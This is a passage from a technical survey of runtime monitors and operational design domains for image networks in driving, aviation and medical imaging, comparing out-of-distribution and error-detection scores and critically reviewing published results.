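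Borrowed features may be too stable for a monitor. *The Constant Eye* (2026) compares the features of one driving scene under many changes of appearance. Those from DINOv3, a newer relative of DINO, stayed nearly the same, while those from the image network inside another driving system broke up and scattered. Stability is desirable in a driving system's own features, but a monitor could miss failures of the perception network if the borrowed features hardly change. The paper's evidence is a set of plots, but Keser and colleagues report a result consistent with this concern, in which the largest DINOv2 model, with a flow, missed 54% of the scenes in dense fog.

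Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, look for disagreement between the two sets of features. They train a monitor to predict whether YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, has missed anyone in an image. A monitor like SAFE can't score this kind of error, because when a detector overlooks a pedestrian, there is no box to examine.

The monitor takes YOLOv8's internal feature maps at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and a summary of the whole image from DINO in 768 numbers. A trainable module merges the three maps and combines them with the DINO summary. Two further modules then reduce the merged YOLOv8 features and the DINO summary to vectors of 64 numbers each, $e_{\text{YOLO}}$ and $e_{\text{DINO}}$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

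$$s(x) = \frac{e_{\text{YOLO}} \cdot e_{\text{DINO}}}{\lVert e_{\text{YOLO}} \rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{DINO}} \rVert}$$

Training raises the score for images in which YOLOv8 found every person and lowers it for images in which YOLOv8 missed at least one, while YOLOv8 and DINO stay fixed. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so an image that neither network can represent meaningfully should trigger a warning by default.

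Zimmermann and colleagues used about 64,000 images of people from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, for training and calibration, and 2,693 for testing. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the full test set and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. Standard out-of-distribution scores on YOLOv8's own features, including nearest neighbours, raised the 64.3% to 65.5% at best. Most of YOLOv8's misses on familiar kinds of photograph evidently don't look unusual in its feature space.

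That comparison favours the new method because it learned from labelled failures and the older scores did not. A monitor trained on the same labels with DINO features alone reached 69.1%. One that used both networks but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier reached 83.7%, so most of the gain comes from combining the two sets of features rather than from the angle.

The advantage nearly disappears on images unlike the photographs in COCO. On six collections that range from sketches and tattoos to bad weather, with the threshold unchanged, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of people on average without a monitor and 34.2% in the images that the monitor accepted. Using nearest neighbours instead gave 32.8%. In bad weather, the case closest to driving, the monitor raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for novel domains as well, but its own results contradict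 this. The method also runs two large networks on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay, and they suggest that the check could run only every few frames on video.

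## Can the region be stated in conditions that people can check?

Engineers write an ODD in terms such as fog, speed, scanner model or patient age, but a boundary in feature space is set by features that have no names. A monitor might reject a mammogram because its squared Mahalanobis distance, computed from 512 such features, is 700 and the cut-off is 570. A radiologist can check whether a patient has an implant and a driver can see fog, but neither can check whether the 212th feature is too high. A regulator also cannot tell from the coordinates whether a region covers the uses that a manufacturer advertises.

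Conditions are hard to state partly because everyday terms have no exact definition in pixels. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) tries to specify what a pedestrian detector should detect. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" only as "human", which is no easier to find in an image. The paper concludes that engineers must treat the training dataset as part of the specification and make it as correct and complete as the written requirements. A regulator can look through such a dataset, but it doesn't provide a list of conditions to check.

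Much of the work on closing this gap comes from aviation, where engineers have long specified the altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft must function.

### The landing specification

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, wrote the specification for the network that finds a runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It starts with six quantities that an aircraft can measure without the camera:

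| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The aiming point is a marked spot 300 metres past the start of the runway. The distance and the two path angles fix the aircraft's position relative to it, and yaw, pitch and roll give the aircraft's orientation. At three nautical miles, the limits allow the aircraft to be up to about 390 metres either side of the centreline and about 210 to 370 metres above the runway.

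The specification's other conditions include clear daylight and a fully visible runway, and some of them reflect the limits of the developers' tools. Cappi and colleagues exclude scenes with more than one runway that the aircraft could be approaching, because an object detector has trouble choosing between parallel runways. They limited the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which generated their training images, could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. After they added Microsoft Flight Simulator as an image source, they no longer needed the weather limit.

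Anyone can check a specification like this with simple arithmetic. An aircraft less than 300 metres from the aiming point has already crossed the start of the runway, so its forward camera can't see the whole runway. The shortest permitted distance is 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 metres, so the visibility condition excludes the low end of the permitted range. A monitor that checks only the six ranges would still accept those distances. Dario and colleagues built their ODD monitor this way because the dataset records no weather or lighting conditions.

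Only 7,868 of the 12,212 public training images in the LARD dataset (64%) fall within all six ranges. Cappi and colleagues had earlier plotted the aircraft positions in the training set and found that they spanned the whole approach cone. Both findings can be true, because the images can cover the cone and also extend beyond it. Training on the images outside the ranges may do no harm, but accuracy within the ODD has to be measured only on images inside it. The 7,868 images also show only 27 different runways, which checking the six ranges would not reveal.

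### From flight conditions to image content

Once the conditions are set, engineers have to work out how they limit what the images can contain. Cappi and colleagues first define the image-level ODD as all images that a camera could record during a landing at a very large set of airports, and call this definition unusable. They make it usable by projecting the runway's corners into the image, using the aircraft's position, its attitude and the camera's focal length. This shows where in the image a runway can appear, and in what shapes and sizes.

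They then ask experts which visible features matter. A runway's four-sided outline and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may support a detection, but the network should also be able to detect the runway without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should not matter. Cars or a central divider suggest that the object is a highway. After training, engineers could use explanation methods to see which of these features the network relies on, and correct it if it relies on vegetation. But the list depends on distance. From far away the markings are invisible, and a stretch of highway can have the same outline as a runway.

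*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an operational design domain (ODD) by its parameters, their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often each value occurs. The parameters describe the environment, the aircraft's own state, and the health of its equipment, such as whether a sensor has failed. Engineers start from the conditions in which the whole aircraft must operate and narrow them for each component. In the paper's example, a learned component for take-off must handle speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model inside it covers only altitudes at or above sea level, because too few data exist for take-offs below sea level. The component must therefore leave those take-offs to another function.

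This way of working also exposes errors that a range check can't catch. If a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, the value still looks ordinary. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing it with an independent measurement.

Separate ranges also permit impossible combinations, such as an aircraft standing still on a runway at 15,000 feet, where no airports exist. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, avoid this by building the ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$ that equals 1 at $x_i$ and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines these functions into one score:

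$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \alpha_i(x))$$

For example, a new condition that scores 0.5 for each of two recorded conditions, and 0 for the rest, gets a score of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The condition is inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold, which engineers set with held-out data. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method narrows the functions that contribute most. The result resembles the density estimates that other researchers fit in feature space, but every axis has a name. Still, nobody can read a region made of thousands of recorded points as a list, so a person can only look up a particular condition and see which recorded ones are close to it.

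### Four simple properties of an image

A check of position and attitude can't detect a problem in the picture itself, such as a dirty lens. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, added image checks to a network that looks for people on an air taxi's landing pad. They chose four properties after interviewing experts on machine perception, and scaled each to run from 0 to 1:

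- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, which tends to fall in haze.
- Entropy measures how evenly the image uses the 256 grey levels. With $p(i)$ as the share of pixels at level $i$, it equals $-\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i)$ divided by its maximum of 8. Low contrast gives a low value.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels at which a filter for sharp changes in grey value gives a result of 25 or more.

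For each property, they fit a curve to the values in the training images and reject new images whose values fall in its tails. They also compute a Mahalanobis distance over the four numbers to catch unusual combinations of values. When a one-property check rejects an image, an engineer can see at once which property caused the rejection.

They tested the system on a small drone over a German airfield, with mannequins in place of people. The network's ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10° of vertical. Twelve flights, some deliberately outside these limits, produced 6,993 images. In a random sample of 587 images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. For the images inside the ODD, the figures were 87% and 96%. Several flights went far outside the limits, at an altitude of 80 metres or with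 the camera tilted by 45°, so the comparison doesn't show whether 50 metres is the right altitude limit.

For the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with its camera vertical, well inside the ODD. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights. Only the edge amount differed sharply. It never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. If the experts had not suggested measuring edges, the monitor could hardly have detected the blur.

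Dario and colleagues use the same four properties for the runway network. To evaluate these properties, they added fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to test images but left the position data unchanged, so that checking the landing specification's ranges could not reveal the changes. Such properties are much less useful for detecting semantic shift, because an image of a street with a dog can have the same four values as one with a pedestrian.

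### Rules learned from a detector's mistakes

The methods so far depend on engineers or experts to guess which conditions matter. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn which conditions matter from a detector's mistakes. They ran YOLOv5x6, a published object detector, on 8,753 street scenes from the BDD100K dataset and recorded whether it missed anything in each. They described each scene by eight conditions. Weather, road type and time of day came from the dataset's labels. Brightness, contrast, clearness, and yes-or-no values for blur and low contrast came from the image. They used 6,127 scenes for learning and the other 2,626 for testing.

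The method groups scenes around typical examples, called prototypes. A scene with conditions $o$ belongs to the group with prototype $p$ to the degree

$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p \rVert^2 / \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the group's spread. Membership is 1 at the prototype and one half at a distance of $\sigma$. Rules with gradual membership of this kind are called fuzzy rules. Each group has one, which predicts reliable or unreliable detection for scenes that resemble its prototype. A reviewer can look at a photograph of the prototype to see what kind of scene the rule covers. The rules judge one scene at a time, whereas *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that learn from sequences of observations to predict when a system is about to leave its ODD.

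Salvi and colleagues obtained ten groups and classed eight as reliable. From these they wrote an ODD that covers city streets and highways in clear, partly cloudy, overcast or snowy weather, at any time of day. It leaves out rain and fog, and it has two specific exclusions:

| Excluded scene | Brightness | Contrast score | Clearness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street on a clear night | 18.167 | 2.18 | 0.12 |
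| City street on an overcast day | 111.2 | 3.284 | 0.48 |

People can read these exclusions but would struggle to apply them. Each is a single point with no range around it, so a driver can't tell from it how dark a street has to be before the system should switch off. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one prototype may represent its group poorly.

They also used the rules as a monitor on the 87% of test scenes that fell inside this ODD. They claim in the abstract that it improves safety more than other monitors do, but their results show the opposite. The detector missed something in about 41% of these scenes, and the monitor caught about 4% of those cases, while random guessing caught about half. The fuzzy monitor raised fewer false alarms, in 1.4% of all scenes compared with 24% for random guessing. When it rejected a scene, the detector had missed something 55% of the time, which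 is only somewhat above the overall rate of 41%.

Misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car occurred in about 0.5% of scenes, and the fuzzy monitor caught none of them. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to having already restricted the operational design domain to reliable conditions, which left little for a monitor to improve. That may explain the result for collision-relevant misses, since there were only about a dozen, but it can't explain the result for misses in general, since there were hundreds.

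They then built a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, for a car that meets a stopped vehicle. They estimated the crash rate by multiplying three rates. The detector misses an object in the critical area ahead in 23% of frames. At 40 kilometres per hour and ten frames a second, with a stopped car every 500 metres, the chance of meeting one is 0.0022 per frame. They treat every miss as a crash, so the third rate is 1. The result is 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 per hour of driving.

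The true figure would be far lower, because in Salvi and colleagues' scenario the car loses track of an object only after nine misses in a row, and a crash takes five more. But they don't estimate how often that happens, and they leave a safety expert to decide what rate is acceptable. The example shows how to link readable conditions to a claim about the whole car, but the numbers don't support a claim that the car is safe.

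### How a classifier treats patients it has not seen

In medicine, many of the conditions that people can check are facts about the patient, and developers may have no images from some groups of patients. *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models*, by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2024), proposes a way to anticipate how a classifier will handle images from such patients.

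One way to test a chest X-ray classifier is to take images from three patients of the same sex, race, age group and COVID status, and blend them pixel by pixel in many proportions. The classifier labels every blend. A blend has no true label, but all three patients belong to the same class, so the share of blends given that class indicates how much of the surrounding space the classifier assigns to it. The test averages this share over fifty sets of three for each patient group. If the share is consistently larger for one class than for the other, the classifier has a "preferred" class.

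The test used classifiers trained only on Black and white patients in their forties or sixties. On new patients from these groups, the COVID classifier was right about equally often for negative patients (63%) and positive ones (62%). On the blends, however, it favoured "negative". It also did so for patients of other races and ages, where it was right for 76% of negative patients but only 57% of positive ones. Overall AUROC hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the shift towards missed infections.

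The prediction did not hold everywhere. The race classifier tended to predict "white", and it did label 71% of patients from races absent from its training data as white. But among Black and white patients of ages absent from that data, its accuracy was about the same for both races.

Decision region analysis predicts which mistakes a classifier will tend to make outside its safe region, but not where the region ends. Burgon and colleagues say it can't rank two models by how well they generalise, and they tested it with one type of network and one image collection. It also depends on which facts about patients are recorded. If the records don't mention implants, the method can't form a group for patients who have them.

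### Conditions that nobody listed

Cappi and colleagues note that a list of operating conditions could go on forever, depending on the level of detail. Any real list is therefore incomplete, so some inputs that should be excluded will satisfy every condition on it. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data. In their example, an aircraft at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet gets the response suited to Mach 0.225 because nobody listed air temperature as a parameter. They argue that a monitor may be unable to detect such cases, since engineers who could detect the missing condition would already have listed it.

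The argument works for a model that receives only altitude and Mach number, because those two numbers contain no information about temperature. It is weaker for images, which record many conditions that nobody listed. A feature-space monitor can reject an image as unusual without identifying what is unusual about it. For example, the best monitor that Keser and colleagues tested caught 98% of street scenes with foreign objects painted in, without a list of those objects. Feature collapse remains a problem, however, and it is unclear whether such a monitor would have caught the reflective strips that defeated the Honda CR-V, a condition few engineers would have thought to list.

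Christensen and colleagues leave learned detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own safety assurance and ODD. This is a strong objection to replacing a list of conditions with a feature-space monitor. It matters less if the list and the monitor run together and either can reject an input. A poor monitor would then raise false alarms and miss inputs it should reject, but the system would still reject everything that the list excludes.

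However, a rejection is harder to act on when the monitor doesn't name the condition that caused it. A driver who learns only that the image is unusual doesn't know whether to clean the lens or slow down for fog. Engineers can sometimes identify the condition afterwards. Kaakai and colleagues recommend that engineers study data from outside the ODD encountered in service and use them to revise the ODD. Engineers could do the same with images that a feature-space monitor rejects, and would soon trace a batch of blurred frames to the tape on the lens. But they can only identify conditions this way if the conditions trigger the monitor, and only after a vehicle or clinic has encountered them.

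## Does being close to the training data mean the prediction is right?

A feature-space monitor reacts only to inputs with unusual features. It therefore protects a driver or a patient only if strange inputs get unusual features and most wrong predictions come from strange inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute the first assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that strange inputs often get ordinary features. Guérin and colleagues dispute the second, arguing that many errors occur on ordinary inputs, so even a perfect detector of strange inputs would miss them.

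### Strange inputs with ordinary features

A network trained to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks may rely on features such as fur, but its training does not reward features that distinguish cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a network on only those three classes to 95% accuracy, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

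This is feature collapse. Li and colleagues conclude from it, more generally, that a distance score measures how far an input's features are from the training features, not whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Networks with only three classes are especially open to this criticism, so they repeated the test with four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each network and each collection of outside images, they trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of both inside and outside images and tested it on new ones. They call this classifier an oracle because a real monitor wouldn't have the outside images to learn from, and they treat its error as the lowest that any feature-based method could reach. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains categories that aren't among ImageNet's 1,000, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate inside from outside images.

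The floor is probably a little less firm than suggested, because the oracle uses a flat boundary and a curved one might separate some points that a flat one can't. But a working monitor has to set its boundary without any examples from outside the safe region, so it is much more likely to do worse than the oracle than to do better.

Ordinary Mahalanobis distance did much worse, largely because it adds up deviations in every direction of feature space, including the many in which outside images look just like inside ones. Suppose there are 512 Gaussian features. The squared distance of an ordinary input is then about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An outside input shifted by four standard deviations in a single direction adds only 16 to this, or half a standard deviation of the squared distance, which is easy to miss. If the monitor used only 32 directions, including the right one,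 the standard deviation would be 8, and the same increase of 16 would be fairly easy to notice.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the inside and outside features together, and kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 worked best. AUROC rose by over 10 points on average. For the two transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle.

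Developers can't use this trick, because choosing the directions requires outside images, and the best directions vary with the images used. With one of the transformers, using the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made the monitor worse at detecting close-up textures and pictures from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Some published scores try to discount irrelevant directions using the training data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, these scores made little difference to detection with the transformers, or made it worse.

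One response is to use features from a network trained on much broader data, which is more likely to have learned about dogs. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, argues that flexible density estimates can detect novelty if the features separate the unfamiliar from the familiar, but that nobody can guarantee that they do. He says developers can at best make sure that the features capture all known variation, and he considers foundation models a practical way to do that. He concludes that safety in an open world can't be proved, and suggests measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions their proofs need.

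Li and colleagues' results fit this view quite well. They compared twelve networks of different sizes and training, and detection generally improved with scale, but only very slowly on ImageNet-OOD. Even for the largest network, a DINOv2 model pretrained on an internet-scale collection, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, and the best practical score's was lower. Broader features therefore help, but they leave some detection errors that no choice of distance is likely to remove.

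### Confidence, energy and disagreement

A monitor can also ignore the features and look at the network's output. The simplest such score is the largest softmax probability, and the monitor rejects an input when it is low. A common alternative, the energy score, uses the raw class scores $z_i$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$s(x) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of (10, 5, 5) and (2, −3, −3) both give the first class a probability of 0.987, but their energy scores are about 10 and 2. An energy monitor can therefore flag an input that activates every class only weakly, even when its softmax probability is high.

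Ensembles take more computation because developers train several networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree. If two networks both give equal odds to a cat and a dog, the picture itself is probably ambiguous. If one is sure of a cat and the other of a dog, their average prediction is the same, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Researchers call this second kind of uncertainty epistemic, and many regard it as the principled way to detect unusual inputs.

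Li and colleagues object that all these scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, which can be high even for an ordinary input. Many ImageNet photographs show several things at once, so more than one label is defensible, and networks are less certain about them. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD images, confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

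A network can also be confident about an input unlike its training data. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, and the energy score did no better than the softmax. The energy score uses information that the softmax discards, but it is still computed entirely from the scores for known classes, and stripes can produce a high score for one of those classes.

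Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three outside image collections, using thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images. Softmax monitors accepted 66.5% of the outside images on average, and energy monitors also accepted more than 60%.

They argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect strange inputs because it shrinks as training data grow, while the inputs stay just as strange. They tested this by estimating the uncertainty in a network's final layer as they trained that layer on more and more pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection got worse with more data and approached that of a single network. The experiment rather favours their argument, since the features were fixed and only one simple layer could vary. Separately trained deep networks learn different features and may still disagree about strange inputs after training on much more data. But they won't necessarily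 disagree, and several networks that all learned to recognise fur could all be sure that a dog is a cat.

Developers can instead train the network to be unsure about a collection of outside images, a method called outlier exposure. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new kinds of object, though not of handwritten digits, which look little like the images used for the exposure. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered or differently collected images by over 10%. Training a car to notice unknown objects in this way might therefore make it worse at recognising pedestrians in the rain.

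Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

### Why image likelihoods do not settle the matter

A generative model learns the distribution of the training images directly, without class labels, so it avoids the problem that a classifier keeps only what separates its classes. It can assign a density to any new image, and it seems natural to reject images with a low one. But the odds that an image comes from outside depend on two densities:

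$$\frac{p(\text{outside} \mid x)}{p(\text{inside} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{outside})}{p(x \mid \text{inside})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{outside})}{p(\text{inside})}$$

A generative model of the training images supplies only $p(x \mid \text{inside})$. Li and colleagues show why this is not enough with an example in which each input is a single number. Inside inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and outside inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the inside inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, so a monitor that uses it gives them the same score. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the outside curve as under the inside one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the inside curve. The perfect model gets an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of both curves, gets 0.92, because its density falls from left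 to right and so ranks the numbers correctly from most to least likely to be inside.

The same thing happens with real features. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a network's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As the fit got worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

Modern image generators can also fail to detect unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to restore images after random noise has been added, expecting it to restore unfamiliar images badly. When trained on ImageNet, the model detected iNaturalist photographs reasonably well but failed completely on textures. It could often restore textures unlike anything in its training data, presumably because much of the task involves local patterns of pixels rather than objects.

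In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend methods that compare two densities. Others had introduced these likelihood ratios to fix the failures of single densities, but Zhang and Wischik argue that the ratio is the principled method in its own right. The formula above supports them and answers the theoretical complaint. But in practice, developers still have to supply a density for outside images without knowing what those images will be. A ratio designed to detect textures may do little to detect an unfamiliar animal.

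### Errors on ordinary inputs

Guérin and colleagues asked what would follow if a monitor could recognise outside inputs perfectly. They built 54 scenarios from three image collections, two types of network, and nine sets of outside images for each collection. The outside sets contained new kinds of object, familiar objects in images that were too bright, blurred or coarse, or adversarial images, which carry tiny changes designed to make a network fail. Because the researchers knew which images were from outside, they could simulate a detector that rejected all of them and nothing else.

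This perfect detector caught every error on new kinds of object, since a network can't be right about those. But it also accepted every error the network made on ordinary test images. Even in most scenarios with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of all errors. It missed a larger share with altered and adversarial images, and also rejected many correct predictions.

The 7% figure depends heavily on the share of outside images, which is high in these tests. Take a network that is right about 93.7% of ordinary images, like the one in the brightness example. If half of 20,000 inputs show new kinds of object, the network makes 10,630 errors, and the perfect detector misses the 630 on ordinary images, or 6%. If only one input in a hundred is new, which seems more realistic for a car on familiar roads, the detector misses about 86% of the errors. The detector is no worse, but most of the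 errors are now on ordinary inputs, which it accepts by design.

Guérin and colleagues recommend grading monitors by the errors they catch, which can change which monitor looks best. When they compared six monitors this way, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught clearly the largest share of errors. That advantage didn't appear when they graded the monitors on outside images. Fitting the box monitor only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of its rejections that were justified. This small gain was consistent across scenarios.

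This goal also changes how we should judge some of the failures above. It is sensible for a monitor meant to catch errors to flag ordinary photographs with several plausible labels, because the network is more likely to get them wrong, though Li and colleagues criticize confidence scores for doing so. When a network confidently labels a dog as a cat, the confidence score fails by either standard.

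Images unlike the training data are still useful as test conditions. Ferreira and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, point out that a monitor may catch errors well under one kind of threat and badly under another. They recommend testing it under every threat that a safety analysis identifies, and still scoring it on whether it catches wrong predictions rather than unusual images.

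### Detectors graded by the errors they miss

A detector can recognise outside images well without being able to tell which predictions are wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that share the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently. One of the most consistent detectors of outside images was GRAM, which compares statistics of the features from many layers with those of the training images. It separated outside images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.90, whether or not the network had classified the ordinary images correctly. At separating correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary images, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Nearest neighbours scored 0.63 on that task and softmax confidence 0.85.

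So a monitor can be good at detecting outside images and still give no information about ordinary errors. Softmax confidence has the reverse problem. It separated outside images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.68. A softmax monitor can't easily distinguish an outside image from an ordinary hard one, though this may not matter if the fallback is the same for both.

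In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested how well 20 detectors separate wrong predictions from right ones on shifted images. They used ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity, a set of naturally difficult photographs, and a set of drawings and other renditions. The table gives average AUROC on this task for three networks.

| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
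|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy score | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, length-normalised | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY (softmax plus a feature distance) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

With ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing, meaning it tended to rank wrong predictions as more familiar than right ones. Dividing feature vectors by their length had helped a lot in finding outside images but made little difference here.

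The comparison puts the distance methods at some disadvantage because Shin and Kim calculate AUROC separately for each kind and level of damage, then average the results. This gives a detector no credit for scoring heavily blurred images as riskier than clear ones. A car encounters both in the same stream, so a distance score could be more useful there than the table suggests. But within any one condition, the score is evidently little help in deciding which predictions to trust.

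*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) found the same ranking on ordinary images, but with a smaller gap. For a network that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test photographs, softmax confidence separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance to the mean of the predicted class. The study trained one network once and used a very simple distance measure, so the exact gap means little.

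Softmax confidence is the best single score in the table, but with an AUROC of 0.85 it is still high for many wrong predictions, so these results don't show that it is a safe monitor.

Developers also can't rely on published rankings to choose a detector if they train their network in a non-standard way. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection of outside images improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the level the standard training method reaches, and then declined slightly. The decline was so weak that it is safer to conclude only that further gains in accuracy stop helping. The combination of training method and detector mattered more than either alone and accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC. Several highly ranked detectors did best, or nearly so, on the standard network, on which their inventors had probably developed them.

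*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) proposes that the best detectors depend in a regular way on the geometry of a network's features, so developers could measure that geometry and shortlist detectors without any outside images. This would help developers choose a detector, but it can't restore differences that the features have lost.

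### Combining scores and monitors

A monitor that uses both confidence and distance should do better than either alone if confidence catches ordinary errors and distance catches strange images. How much better it does depends on whether the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence, which improved the detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a network gives an image of a dog the features of a cat, its output scores will also be those of a cat, because it computes the scores from the features.

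When Gogulapati added the distance to two confidence scores, the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. An ideal combination would have given an unhelpful score no weight, so the drop probably reflects how Gogulapati fitted the weights, using 1,000 images that included only 76 errors.

Shin and Kim explain that such combinations disappoint because a distance score mostly measures how clearly an input belongs to one class rather than another, which softmax confidence already captures. Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 main directions of variation from the features and measures distance only in those that remain, which for ViT-B/16 means 256 of 768. It finds the distance to the 100th nearest training image among those that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class, and combines this with softmax confidence. A single parameter, set on ordinary images, gives confidence between 70% and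 95% of the weight.

CANARY did at least as well as softmax confidence in 379 of 385 combinations of network and test condition, and its losses in the other six were tiny. As the table shows, the gains are also small, and they are largest for networks whose confidence is least reliable. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method can't catch a confident error on an input that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect, like the dog among the cats.

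The check in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* rejects any prediction whose supporting internal features are absent, so it could catch a runway position that the network computed without detecting a runway. But it would also accept a dog misclassified as a cat if the features that support "cat" were present.

A monitor can give each of two scores its own threshold and accept an input only if it passes both, rather than merging the scores into one. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, on ordinary errors and outside images together. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of ordinary images that the system both accepts and gets right. If developers choose the best thresholds on the test images, two can never do worse than one, because the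 second can be set to accept everything. Even so, the second score added little for outside images that resemble the known classes. On a hundred-class dataset, it raised the best F1 from 67.4% to 67.7% for such images and from 57.0% to 59.2% for very different ones.

They also ran a fairer test, setting the thresholds with one outside collection and applying them to another. Combining the two scores still helped modestly, with an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for softmax confidence alone and 24.9% for a version of the energy score alone.

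Dario and colleagues combine monitors that observe different things, which makes the monitors more likely to fail on different inputs. For the runway network, they first check the flight conditions and the four simple image properties. The network then runs, and a box monitor compares its output scores with those of correct detections. They class a monitor as checking the model rather than the data if it uses the network's features or outputs, because an odd feature vector may come from a strange image or from an ordinary one that the network has misread. For the same reason, they judge all three monitors against the network's errors.

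A chain of monitors like this addresses the objection of Guérin and colleagues as fully as any current method, because at least one monitor is designed to detect wrong predictions directly. But the false alarms add up. If three monitors each independently reject 5% of the inputs that the network would have handled correctly, the system loses 14% of those inputs. A wrong prediction also still gets through if the aircraft is in the right place, the image has normal contrast and the network's output looks like that of a correct detection.

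## What can be guaranteed about the region, and on what assumptions?

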